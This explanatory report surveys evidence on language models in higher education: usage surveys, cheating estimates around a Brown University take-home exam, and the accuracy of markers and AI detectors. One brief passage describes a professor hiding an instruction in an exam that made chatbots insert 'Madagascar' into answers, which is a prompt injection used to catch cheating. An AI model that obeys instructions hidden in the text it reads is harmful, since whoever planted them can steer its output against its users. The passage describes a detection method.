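# Large language models in higher education: what empirical studies report about honesty, learning, reliability, equity and privacy

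## How students use language models, and how reviews sort the effects

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, and it can then answer questions, summarise articles, translate, and produce essays or computer code on request. A chatbot is a conversational product built on an LLM. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

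OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. University students adopted it faster than researchers could measure the consequences, and a large literature has appeared since. Much of it consists of systematic reviews, which select earlier studies by stated rules and summarise them. The reviews describe the effects in different terms but repeatedly cover five subjects: academic honesty, student learning, the reliability of the answers, equity of access, and privacy. Much more is known about some of these subjects than others, partly because it is much easier to ask students whether they use a chatbot than to find out whether they have learned less because of it.

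### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a student's question, it computes how probable each possible next token is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats the process. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) explains that the underlying design, the transformer, gives different weights to different parts of the preceding text. A pronoun in the fifth sentence can therefore depend on a noun in the first, which is why the answers are so coherent.

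A language model produces probable continuations of a text without checking them against the facts. Its training text includes textbooks and academic websites but also online forums, and it mixes accurate claims with mistaken ones. On a widely covered topic, the probable continuation is usually true because many people have written it down correctly. On a narrow or recent topic, the model can produce a false statement that sounds just as confident. Researchers call such errors hallucinations. Delikoura and colleagues distinguish several types, including gaps in what the model has stored, misreadings of the prompt, and separate facts combined into one false statement. Companies have since reduced these errors by adding web search and further training to their chatbots, but the style of an answer is still a poor guide to its accuracy.

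Zhou Yuzhi, a literature student in Xi'an, was revising classical Chinese when a chatbot mixed up two kinds of function word and gave a definition that contradicted the textbook. Had she memorised it, she would have got the exam question wrong. 刘, 程 and colleagues (2026) report her case in *超九成受访大学生将AI作为“全能学伴”*, a China Youth Daily article that also presents a survey of 1,032 students, 57% of whom had met wrong or outdated answers. That figure counts students who noticed a problem, so it leaves out errors that nobody spotted, and the share of answers that were wrong could be far lower.

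Most students use the publicly available version of a general-purpose chatbot. Teachers can also turn a chatbot into a course tutor by giving it instructions, materials or limits for a particular course. The distinction matters for learning because teachers can instruct a course tutor to withhold full solutions.

### What "use" means in the surveys

Britain has some of the most detailed figures. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the third annual poll by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025, and the results were weighted by gender, type of institution and year of study to better match the student population. Kortext, a company whose AI tool for textbooks is one of the survey's own examples, sponsored the work. The survey found that 95% of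 students had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 edition and 92% in 2025, and that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, meaning any essay, exam or assignment that counts towards a grade.

Stephenson and Armstrong put the margin of error at about 3%. That is the largest it can be, and it applies when answers split evenly. For a figure of 94%, a sample of this size gives a margin of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. Sampling error is therefore a minor concern here, and the wording of the questions is a bigger one.

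The 95% comes from a question about using AI for any purpose, including hobbies and jobs, with examples ranging from ChatGPT to Google Translate and YouTube's automatic captions. Only 56% selected the option of generating text with tools such as ChatGPT, down from 64% a year before, though some students may not think of asking a chatbot for an explanation as generating text. The 94% comes from a list of things students have "ever done" when preparing assessed work, so it includes students who asked for an explanation just once. Both figures measure how many students have used AI, and are weak evidence of how much a typical student relies on it.

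Surveys that ask about frequency give lower numbers. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed nearly 3,800 students in the United States in autumn 2025, and about one in five used AI for coursework every day, according to The EDU Ledger. Route Fifty's *Surveys highlight AI's growth, uncertain future in higher education* (2026) reports that 57% of students in the same survey used it at least weekly, while 13% never used it for schoolwork. The Chinese students surveyed by 刘 and colleagues were heavier users, with 47% using AI for study almost every day.

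British students use AI for assessed work mostly to explain concepts (61%) and summarise articles (49%). Around 40% ask it for research ideas, and about as many use it to structure their thoughts. A quarter have generated text and then edited it before putting it into their work. Another measure, the share who have put AI text in directly, is 12%, compared with 3% in the survey's 2024 edition and 8% in 2025.

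These figures do not measure the rate of cheating, because whether a use breaks the rules depends on the assignment, and the survey did not collect assignment rules. Asking what a term means is ordinary studying, and Stephenson and Armstrong point out that many students will have been encouraged or even instructed to use AI as universities begin to teach and assess AI skills. In the survey, 38% of respondents said their university provides AI tools. A little over a third agreed that it encourages them to use AI, and about as many disagreed. Even the 12% figure is ambiguous, since a course may permit or require a passage of AI text if the student declares it. Only 15% of students consider it acceptable to insert AI text directly, while 58% accept asking a chatbot to explain a concept.

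The question in the Chinese survey suits this purpose better, because students chose the description closest to how they work. A quarter take only ideas from AI and do all the core work themselves. Another 36% use it to gather material but write the core themselves, and 27% have it produce a first draft that they revise heavily. About 10% edit the output lightly, and just under 2% use it almost unchanged.

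### Five categories, and what does not fit them

In *Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education*, Yan, Sha and colleagues (2023) reviewed 118 papers from 2017 to 2022 and found 53 educational tasks that researchers had tried to automate, such as grading essays and writing test questions. They assessed the ethics of these systems in terms of transparency, privacy, equality and beneficence, the last of which concerns possible harm to students and teachers. Cheating was of little concern and had no category of its own, because researchers built these systems to take over tasks from teachers, and students mainly supplied the essays. Honesty became reviewers' main subject after ChatGPT made it possible for any student to generate an essay.

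Academic integrity is the most common concern in the broadest of the recent reviews, *Navigating ethical considerations and implications of AI chatbots in higher education*. Al-Shamaileh, Hammady and colleagues (2026) searched eight databases in the summer of 2024, screened 4,943 records and kept 109 studies, all but three of them from 2023 and 2024. Academic integrity came up in 73 of the studies, privacy and data security in 43, overreliance and the erosion of critical thinking in 36, accuracy in 33, bias in 29, and equity and inclusivity in six.

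The categories that most closely match the five subjects come from a review of one field, *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI in Higher Computing Education*. In it, Mak, Clear and colleagues (2025) sorted 293 papers on teaching computing at universities. They started from an older framework for the ethics of computing, which covered honesty, reliability, equity and privacy, and added codes for good and bad effects on learning when they found that the papers

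 reported these too. By their coding, 71 papers found that generative AI mostly helped learning and 19 found that it mostly hurt. In a closer analysis of ethical issues, honesty was the most common, with 45 papers; reliability and equity had seven each and privacy had six.

Delikoura and colleagues used stricter inclusion criteria. From 3,453 records, they kept 70 empirical studies across all levels of education, excluding papers that reported only people's perceptions. They separate risks in the model itself, such as hallucination and bias, from risks that arise when learners rely on it, such as weaker independent study skills. They mention cheating in their background discussion but not in their summary of risks. A plausible reason is that cheating is easy to discuss and ask about but hard to observe directly, so a review limited to measured outcomes will cover it less.

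Two earlier reviews show that the early evidence was limited. *Ethical Implications of ChatGPT in Higher Education* (Li, Enkhtur and colleagues, 2024) reviews 26 articles in English, Chinese and Japanese from the first seven months of 2023. Eleven reported data, and only six dealt specifically with universities. *Mapping the global evidence around the use of ChatGPT in higher education* (2024) covers 69 studies, of which 19 were empirical and 53 came from high-income countries.

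The table sets four of the reviews side by side. Numbers in brackets are counts of papers.

| Subject | Al-Shamaileh and colleagues | Mak and colleagues | Delikoura and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic honesty | Own theme (73) | Own code (45) | Background only | Under "misinformation harms" |
| Student learning | Benefits, under a separate question (91) | Helped (71), hurt (19) | Weaker independent learning | No area of its own |
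| Reliability | Own theme (33) | Own code (7) | Hallucination, limited robustness | Under "misinformation harms" |
| Equity of access | Own theme (6) | Own code (7) | Background only | Under "automation, access, and environmental harms" |
| Privacy | Own theme (43) | Own code (6) | Risk in the model | Under "information hazards" |
| Bias | Own theme (29) | No code | Risk in the model | Under "discrimination, exclusion and toxicity" |
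| Overreliance | Own theme (36) | Under reliability | Risk to the learner | Under "human-computer interaction harms" |
| Transparency | Own theme (12) | No code | Background only | No area of its own |

Bias, overreliance and transparency do not fit neatly into the five categories. A biased answer is a kind of unreliable answer, but bias is also a matter of equity if the errors fall mainly on some groups of students. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues use bias to cover how unfair outcomes arise, and equity to cover who has access and who benefits. Overreliance is a habit that matters for its effect on learning, but Mak and colleagues place it under reliability because they count dependence among the tool's risks. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues use transparency to refer to whether users can understand how a system reaches its output, while Mak and colleagues discuss it under honesty, where it means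 that students declare their use of AI.

### What a count of papers measures

The counts of 73 papers on integrity and six on equity show how much attention each subject received, not how much harm was found. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues counted any paper that raised a subject, whether or not it measured anything. They included conceptual and policy papers and did not grade the quality of any of them. That was reasonable for a map of ethical concerns, but it means that an essay warning of plagiarism counts as much as a careful study of it.

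The counts also depend on the question a review asks. When Al-Shamaileh and colleagues reviewed the same 109 papers again for implications for students instead of ethical challenges, the count for integrity fell from 73 to 56, overreliance from 36 to 16 and privacy from 43 to 15. Mak and colleagues initially gave each paper only its most salient code, which they note understates some subjects. When they later recoded for ethical issues 29 papers they had first filed as general educational insights, nine concerned reliability and eight honesty, compared with seven and 45 in the main analysis. In the review by Li and colleagues, 25 of the 26 articles raised "misinformation harms", but that heading also covered cheating and problems with assessment, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that scholars in 2023 were preoccupied with false answers.

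Mak and colleagues counted 550 author affiliations in the United States and 87 in New Zealand, the second-highest count, with a marked gap in Africa. Researchers at universities where nearly everyone owns a laptop may have less reason to write about access. Six papers in 109 are therefore not evidence that the problem is small, and the HEPI poll found that students from better-off households use some AI tools more.

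The same caution applies to positive findings. Al-Shamaileh and colleagues counted 91 papers that describe better learning or engagement, the largest number in their review, but "engagement" can mean that students liked the tool.

### Kinds of evidence

Opinion surveys are the cheapest way to learn what students do, but they depend on students' memory and candour. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, show how much of a problem candour might be. In September 2026 they surveyed 1,003 US college students, asking first about classmates and then about the students themselves. Only 8% said they copy and paste AI text with little editing, but 50% thought their peers do, according to the survey's page at Dartmouth (2026). Presumably some students under-report their own conduct and some are too suspicious of others, but the survey can't determine how much each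 contributes to the gap. The figures also don't strictly contradict each other, since half of all students could have the same few classmates in mind.

Self-report is even weaker evidence about learning. In the HEPI poll, 49% of students said AI had improved their student experience, but this doesn't measure what they learned. Stephenson and Armstrong describe a study by Queen Mary University of London and partners abroad in which medical students worked through virtual patient cases in four conditions, with or without AI support and with or without feedback. Students with AI support and no feedback scored lowest and were the most confident. If students can be most confident when they perform worst, asking them whether they have learned is not enough.

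Interviews reach fewer people than questionnaires but explore their views in more depth. In a study summarised by Mak and colleagues, Zastudil and colleagues interviewed instructors and students about generative AI. The students said they were willing to cheat with it on assignments whose value they did not see. Interviews can reveal motives that questionnaires do not list, but they cannot establish how common those motives are.

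Usage logs are a chatbot's records of what people typed and when. They don't depend on students remembering their use or being willing to admit it. But they can be incomplete, because a student may put questions to the university's course tutor and write the essay with a private account. Logs also rarely show whether the student read the answer, checked it or pasted it.

An observational study compares students who used a chatbot with students who did not, without any intervention by the researchers. According to Mak and colleagues' summary, Chen and colleagues found learning losses among students who used generative AI in assessments, and the losses grew with the amount of presumed plagiarism. This pattern could arise because copying damages learning or because students who are already struggling copy more. Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as earlier grades,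 but not for others.

A randomised experiment addresses this by assigning the chatbot to students at random. With enough students, the groups will be alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so later differences can be attributed to the chatbot. For learning, the outcome that matters is usually a test taken without AI. The findings are narrow, however, because many experiments last an hour or a few weeks and use one task and one version of one model. Most of the studies that Delikoura and colleagues reviewed used GPT models, mainly GPT-3.5 and to a lesser degree GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023 and has since replaced. Findings about how often those models erred will date quickly, but findings about what happens when students skip the effort of working something out may last longer.

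Some studies test only the software, so they provide direct evidence about its reliability but not about what students do with its output. For example, Kooli, as cited in the review by Delikoura and colleagues, compared ChatGPT's scores for social science essays with those of human graders and found a correlation of 0.46, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no such relation.

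Experiments measure learning on different tests, and three points on one exam are not three points on another. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread:

effect = (average score with the chatbot − average score without it) ÷ SD of the scores

If the group without the chatbot averages 60 on an exam, the group with it averages 63, and the standard deviation (SD) is 10, the effect is 0.3 SD. Assuming scores follow the usual bell curve, a gain of that size would move a student from the middle of the first group to about the 62nd percentile of that group. A gain of 0.5 SD would move the same student to the 69th percentile, and a gain of 1 SD to the 84th. Chance makes these estimates less precise in small studies. With 100 students in each group, the margin of error is nearly 0.3 SD either way, so an experiment of that size cannot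 reliably distinguish a modest benefit from none.

With the common unit, reviewers can also average results across studies. A systematic review that does this is a meta-analysis, and a well-known one on ChatGPT and learning has since been retracted. But dividing by the SD does not make the tests themselves alike. The same three points become 0.6 SD in a class whose scores are bunched together with an SD of 5. And a gain of 0.6 SD on exercises that students solved with the chatbot open is a different result from the same gain on an unaided test a month later, although both would count as 0.6 in the average.

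## A take-home exam at Brown University and the extent of cheating

Most of the evidence on academic honesty comes from what students say about themselves, but some comes from exam marks. In spring 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economist who has taught at Brown University in the United States for 34 years, gave a class a take-home exam and came to suspect that most of the students had used ChatGPT. He held the next exam in a supervised room, and the average mark fell by half.

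### The course

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown and wounded nine. Two of the wounded were taking a class with Serrano. Many students were still anxious about sitting in a classroom, so Serrano planned take-home exams for Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory, an advanced, mathematical course whose exams had always been supervised. The midterm was closed-book, so students were not allowed to use notes. Because they had practically unlimited time, Serrano set harder questions than usual. Pascual (2026) reports in *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* that the questions changed some assumptions of the models taught in class and asked students to prove whether certain statements were still true.

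The course had never had more than 30 students, and once had eight, but this time 86 enrolled. According to Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, the syllabus had announced the take-home format, and Serrano now wonders whether that attracted more students.

The midterm took place on 5 March. The average was 96%, compared with 65 to 80% in earlier years, and 40 students scored 100. The graders then put the questions to ChatGPT. Serrano told Gioino (2026), in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’*, that one question has a short, direct proof, but ChatGPT produced a roundabout argument that also appeared in dozens of students' answers.

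Serrano told the class about these findings and made the final an in-person exam. The midterm would count only if the marks on the two exams had a roughly similar distribution. Eighteen students then dropped the course, and nine stayed enrolled but did not attend the final. The 59 who sat the three-hour exam averaged 48.6%. No earlier final in the course had averaged below 65%, according to the Inside Higher Ed report quoted in Slashdot's *Brown Professor Suspects Majority of His Class Used AI To Cheat* (2026). Nineteen students failed. Only two students came within 10% of their midterm mark, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in person*. Serrano voided the midterm and made the final worth 80% of the course grade.

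### What the marks show about the class

Both averages in the fall from 96% to 48.6% were unusual. The midterm average was at least 16 points above the usual range, on a harder exam, and the final average was at least 16 points below that of any earlier final. Outside help in March would explain the high midterm average, but it can't directly explain the low final average, because help on one exam does not lower scores on the next.

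A rough calculation shows how much help the midterm average implies. Suppose every student who had help scored 100 and the rest averaged *h*. Then:

share of the class with help = (96 − *h*) ÷ (100 − *h*)

If the students without help matched the best earlier average, 80, then 80% of students had help, or about 69. If unlimited time raised the average without help to 90, the share is still 60%, or about 52 students. These are minimum figures for each value of *h*, because the share must be larger if some students who had help still lost marks. Serrano's own estimate of at least 50 cheaters, reported in The Next Web's *‘We cannot choose to become idiots’*, fits an *h* of about 90.

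The result is sensitive to *h*, though. If the students without help had averaged 95, the share would drop to 20%, or about 17 students. The midterm marks are consistent with this, but it is hard to believe that students who could average 95 unaided on an unusually difficult midterm would average below 50 on the final in the same term.

The pattern of departures points the same way. Of the 27 students who left or stayed away, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. If leaving had nothing to do with the midterm mark, the expected number would be about 13. Among the 59 who stayed, 18 had a perfect score. Normally the students at the top of a class have the least reason to quit. (An honest student might also leave on hearing that a perfect mark would probably not count, but it is hard to see why so many would.)

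Neither these departures nor the three scores of zero on the final caused the low final average. Assuming the other five leavers had typical marks, the 59 students who stayed must have averaged roughly 95% on the midterm. Without the three zeros, the final average is still only about 51%.

### Other explanations

Sag's *AI, Accommodations, and Assessment Integrity* discusses the case under the heading "A natural experiment". The term usually means that circumstances have changed one thing and left the rest alone, roughly as a researcher would. At Brown, the questions, the time limit, the material covered and the students' expectations all changed along with the supervision.

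A harder final would lower the average even without cheating. Earlier finals never averaged below 65%, which makes this explanation less likely, but this year's paper could have been unusually difficult. The time limit could also have hurt students who had prepared for an exam without one, and taking the exam in a supervised room brought back the anxiety that Serrano had tried to spare them.

The make-up of the class probably matters more. The course usually attracts a small group of strong students, but this time enrollment was almost three times as high, perhaps because of the exam format. Suppose 30 of the 59 students who sat the final were the usual sort and averaged 70. The other 29 would then have averaged about 26, which is low but possible for people who had expected never to sit a supervised exam. The change in who enrolled could therefore explain most of the low average on the final.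 But it also makes the midterm scores more suspicious, because a weaker class should not set a record on a harder exam.

Weak preparation would have a similar effect. Students who expect help in the exam have little reason to study, and some may also have used a chatbot for the weekly homework. In April, other economists at Brown described the same pattern in the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald (*After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path*). Bobby Pakzad-Hurson reported "perfect performance" on homework and "poor performance" on tests. Exam scores in Sylvia Kuo's classes had fallen in the past year, although the content was roughly unchanged. An exam at the end of one course cannot settle whether chatbots cause students to learn less.

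Students can also cheat on a take-home exam without AI. In 2012 Harvard gave 279 students in a course about Congress a take-home final, and the professor noticed similar answers that suggested forbidden collaboration. Harvard later suspended more than half of the students involved, according to a blog of the American Mathematical Society. Serrano also found signs of collaboration: students who often study together had handed in "absolutely identical" exams, with points lost on the same questions. One student may have used ChatGPT and shared the answer, or a group may have worked the problem out together. The roundabout proof is good evidence that ChatGPT was used, but it can't show how many students consulted it themselves.

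To separate these explanations, an instructor would have to give the same exam, with the same time limit, to students randomly assigned to take it at home or in a supervised room. The difference in their scores would measure the effect of working unsupervised. Adding a third group, who work unsupervised in a room with their notes and each other but no devices, would show how much of that difference depends on chatbots. But a teacher can't fairly give half a class a better chance to cheat on an exam that counts, and students have little reason to cheat on one that doesn't.

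An easier check would have been to ask students to redo two or three of the midterm questions under supervision a few days later. Someone who had found a proof unaided should be able to reproduce most of it. The final came later and asked different questions, so it tested only indirectly whether students had done their own work on the midterm.

Steven Levitt and Ming-Jen Lin made a better comparison in a 2012 science course, summarised by the American research organisation NBER in *How to Catch Cheating Students?* Two students had reported cheating on a midterm where students chose their own seats and only one person monitored the room. Levitt and Lin checked whether neighbours' answers matched more often than expected by chance, and found that about 10% of the class had very likely cheated. Nearly all of the excess matching disappeared on the final, when seats were assigned at random and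 monitoring was increased. Their method compares students within one exam, so a hard exam or a weak class cannot produce the result.

### Why the gap convicts no individual

A class average doesn't show which students cheated. Even if 80% of Serrano's 86 students had help in March, punishing the whole class would punish about 17 who had none. One student scored 95 on both exams. Another who fell from 98 to 45 might have cheated, stopped studying or panicked in the exam room, and the two marks would be the same in each case.

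The roundabout proof is stronger evidence against particular students because it appears in their own scripts. Its strength depends on how often students arrive at the same argument unaided, which the graders could learn only from supervised answers to the same question. Identical scripts are strong evidence of joint work or copying, but they don't show who copied from whom.

An exam at Alcorn State University in Mississippi provided more direct evidence. According to an AI-generated news summary from the OECD, *Mississippi Professor Uncovers Widespread Student Cheating via AI Detection Trick* (2026), Professor Jason Gibson hid an instruction in the midterm that led chatbots to include the word "Madagascar" in their answers, which exposed 32 of 35 students. A student who hands in an irrelevant word like that has to explain it, whatever the rest of the class did. AI detectors also score individual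 exam scripts, but they can lead to false accusations.

### How the university responded

Serrano sent the evidence to the dean of the college and the provost but at first heard nothing. He then took the case to the committee that handles breaches of the academic code, and received a note calling it "a wake-up call". Administrators told him to report each student individually, which he called "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. In July a spokesman told Svrluga that the university was looking into what had happened.

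Serrano's complaint is understandable, since building dozens of separate cases is a lot of work for one teacher. But Brown University's penalties range from a reprimand to expulsion, and a class average is not enough evidence to punish any one student. To void the midterm, Serrano needed to show only that it had failed to measure what students knew, and the marks do show that. Voiding it hurt any honest student who had done better in March than on the final.

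Brown published a report on AI in teaching that summer, *Generative AI in Teaching and Learning (GAITL) Committee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), dated 7 July. It was not a response to Serrano's case, because the committee had delivered a draft in February, before the midterm. The committee collected 693 responses from students, faculty and staff. Three-quarters of the faculty and 74% of the undergraduates who responded were worried about cheating. The committee warns that the respondents are not a representative sample.

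Its review of almost 3,000 syllabi is firmer evidence. Only a quarter of courses in 2023–24 and a third in 2024–25 had any discussion of AI rules. The committee recommended setting baseline rules for the whole university, letting departments publish their own standards, and updating the academic codes. Michael Littman, the committee's co-chair, explained in an August interview published by Brown University (2026) that it is hard to hold students to a standard nobody has stated. That is a problem for essays and homework, but it hardly applies to Serrano's midterm, which was closed-book and for which students signed an integrity pledge.

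Critics found the report too mild. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) contrasts the faculty's worry about cheating with the report's advice to "de-emphasize punishment". But Serrano told The Brown Daily Herald that the committee had done "a decent job" (*University report finds split AI adoption patterns, concerns of risks*, 2026). He no longer gives take-home exams or counts homework towards grades. Princeton's faculty went further in May and voted to put supervisors in every exam room, after 133 years of unsupervised exams.

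### How common AI cheating is

Serrano's class is a poor guide to how many students cheat in an ordinary course. Many of the students in the class may have enrolled because of the exam format, and the exam was unsupervised and counted towards their grade. The result suggests what can happen under those conditions.

Surveys cover far more students. In the HEPI poll, the share who had ever put AI text directly into assessed work rose from 3% to 12% in two years. Each poll had around a thousand students, so even the latest rise, from 8% to 12%, is larger than chance would normally produce, though a different polling organisation produced the 2024 figure.

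Stephenson and Armstrong compare what students do with what they consider acceptable. In 2024, 3% of students had included unedited AI text in their work and 3% considered this acceptable. By 2026, 12% had done it and 15% considered it acceptable. For AI text that students had edited, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference within the margin of error. Across all the uses in the survey, the average gap between practice and approval shrank from 16 percentage points to four in two years, mainly because practice rose closer to the level of approval.

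The 12% who reported pasting in AI text and the 15% who approved of it are both shares of the whole sample and could be largely different people, so the figures don't show that students who do it generally approve of it. Approval also rose, and people admit more readily to things they don't consider wrong. Some of the increase from 3% to 12% could therefore be growing candour, though probably not all of it.

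Small changes in the definition of cheating also affect its estimated rate. Brown's report cites recent American and British surveys for the claim that a quarter of students had submitted assignments completed by AI. In HEPI's 2025 poll, 25% of students had edited AI-generated text before using it, while 8% had used it unedited. The rate is about three times as high if the first group is counted as cheating rather than the second.

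Figures are higher in surveys about cheating in general. According to The Next Web, 29.9% of surveyed Princeton students admitted cheating on at least one exam or assignment, and most of the cheating involved AI. Gioino reports that 47% of surveyed Harvard seniors admitted to cheating, with or without AI.

### Why self-reports may be too low

Even in an anonymous survey, a student who admits to cheating takes a small risk for no benefit, and may not trust that the survey is anonymous. Other students forget that they cheated, or don't think of what they did as cheating. Students who cheat a lot may also be less likely to answer a survey about it.

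Indirect questioning reduces the risk of answering. In the randomised response method, each student tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer honestly. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the researcher can still work out the overall rate:

estimated rate = 2 × (share answering "yes" − 50%)

If 56% answer "yes", the estimate is 12%. With 1,000 students, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, compared with two for a direct question. The method also fails if students don't trust the coin flip to protect them and answer "no" regardless of how it lands.

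A list question doesn't require a coin flip. Half the students see four harmless statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a statement about submitting AI text. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.2, about 20% of students have submitted AI text. Using either method alongside a direct question in the same survey would show how much students underreport. The HEPI poll asked only directly, so the size of its error is unknown.

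Grades provide a check that does not depend on candour. The Decoder describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, of more than 500,000 grades at a large university in Texas. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with many writing and programming assignments. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, and it was 16 points larger in courses that relied heavily on homework than in those that relied more on supervised exams. This comparison is much broader than Serrano's, so the result is harder to attribute to one unusual class. However, it measures the effect on grades rather than the rate of cheating, since students whose teachers allowed AI would also have got better marks.

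### What lecturers believe

Lecturers rarely see how students produce their work. In November 2026 news outlets reported that, according to a study from Manchester and the Basque Country, lecturers overestimate students' use of AI. The news agency pressetext ran the headline *Studenten nutzen KI nur selten zum Betrügen* ("Students rarely use AI to cheat"). Cawley (2026), in *'We need to move beyond a climate of suspicion'*, describes it as a study of "major gaps" in how lecturers and students see AI. If such a gap is based on students' own accounts, it is as ambiguous as the one in the Dartmouth survey, because lecturers may be too suspicious or students may be under-reporting.

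Lecturers' estimates may be unreliable in any case. *Still emerging* (Song, 2026), a survey of staff and students at one institution, found that staff varied widely in how they used AI and how well they understood it. Many would have struggled to recognise educationally appropriate uses, or to tell how much their students used AI in those ways. The students mainly used the tools to improve their language and produce text.

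One striking case can also change what lecturers expect. After hearing about Serrano's midterm, Pakzad-Hurson said he didn't see how any faculty member could have confidence in a take-home exam. His doubt about the format is reasonable, because lecturers can't tell from an unsupervised exam which students did the work themselves. The midterm would be a much weaker reason to suspect the students in another course.

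## Whether markers and software can identify AI-written work

Researchers have tested whether AI-written work can be identified by mixing AI-written answers into real exam scripts and by testing AI detectors, programs that score how likely it is that an LLM wrote a text. Markers were bad at spotting the AI-written answers. The best detectors are now very good at recognising AI wording, but universities usually want to know whether the student did the work, which is harder to tell from the text.

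### A blind test at the University of Reading

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports how the University of Reading, in England, tested its own markers in the summer of 2023. The researchers obtained university accounts for 33 invented psychology students and submitted 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to the exams of five undergraduate modules. Real students submitted 1,134 scripts, so AI wrote about one in twenty of the total. Students took the exams at home and could use notes and the internet, but the rules prohibited AI. The exams for three modules required four short answers, and those for the other two required a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a request for academic references, and edited its answers only to make minor formatting changes and remove stray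 reference lists.

The markers did not know about the experiment. They had the usual advice on spotting misconduct, such as watching for answers that seemed too good to be true or citations that did not support the point, and nearly all of them knew that students might use ChatGPT. The marking system had no AI detector, but some markers pasted suspicious answers into online detectors.

Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. None of the 17 essays raised any concern. On average, the AI scripts scored just over five percentage points, or half a degree class, higher than the real students' scripts. Only 16% of real scripts beat the median AI mark in their module. In the one final-year module, the AI scripts scored towards the bottom of the range, but there were only three AI scripts in that module.

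With 63 scripts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 15%. Scarfe and colleagues think the observed 6% probably overstates how much real cheating markers catch, because students would edit the output. That seems right for careful students. But markers who had been told to expect AI would surely have flagged more scripts, including some written honestly. The experiment can't measure how often markers suspect honest students, because nobody knows which of the 1,134 real scripts were free of AI.

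Lecturers have read a great deal of AI text since 2023, but the models also write better, and a small later test gives little reason to think that readers have caught up. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, human raters judged 30 texts by people, 30 by AI and several mixtures. They correctly identified five of the human texts and three of the AI texts. They mistook 13 of the human texts for AI and more than half of the AI texts for mixtures.

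According to research cited in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), AI experts can identify AI writing. Universities can't have an expert read every essay, so many use software instead.

### How detectors work, and how often they are wrong

Some detectors run the text through a language model and record how probable the model found each token, given the tokens before it. They then calculate the text's perplexity:

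perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the token probabilities)

Some detectors measure a text's perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts its tokens well. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. LLMs choose mostly likely tokens, so their writing tends to score low, while people choose less predictable words and tend to score higher. Other detectors are classifiers, which developers train on large collections of human and AI texts to tell the two apart. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff at which a text counts as AI-written. A stricter cutoff produces fewer false positives, which are human texts labelled as AI, but it misses more AI text.

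Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on versions of the same passages written by four AI models. The human texts were news articles, blog posts, novels, reviews and résumés. GPTZero and OriginalityAI wrongly flagged at most 1% of the longer passages and between 1 and 2.4% of the short reviews. Pangram, the most accurate, wrongly flagged none of the novels or résumés and less than 1% of anything else, and it missed no more than 2% of the AI passages in any genre. A free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, flagged between 31 and 78% of the human texts.

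These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each genre, choosing the one that worked best on that same collection. But Pangram's results held up when they varied the threshold, and later tests produced similar results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026, at their default settings, on 495 passages that established writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. Each of the three missed at most two of 297 passages that AI had written from a simple prompt. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version of Pangram flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period.

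None of these texts were student essays. The nearest evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which tested Pangram and GPTZero on essays applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false-positive rates when only a clear "AI" verdict counted. Counting "mixed" verdicts as well raised the rates. Counting both mixed and less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. A lecturer who accuses a student on a "mixed" verdict is therefore using a much less reliable test than the one that produced the very low rates.

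### AI wording and the writer's own ideas

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Notre Dame in the United States, seems at first to contradict these findings. The researchers collected 642 research-paper abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Nearly half dated from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve the prose, then ran the originals and the rewrites through the detectors Pangram and GPTZero.

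Neither GPTZero nor Pangram flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini reworded those abstracts, GPTZero flagged 38% of them and Pangram flagged 64%. Of the reworded abstracts from the later period, GPTZero flagged 49% and Pangram flagged 80%. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a similar result from Wang and colleagues, in which 97 to 100% of human-written letters were classified as human, but 75 to 85% were classified as AI after ChatGPT polished them.

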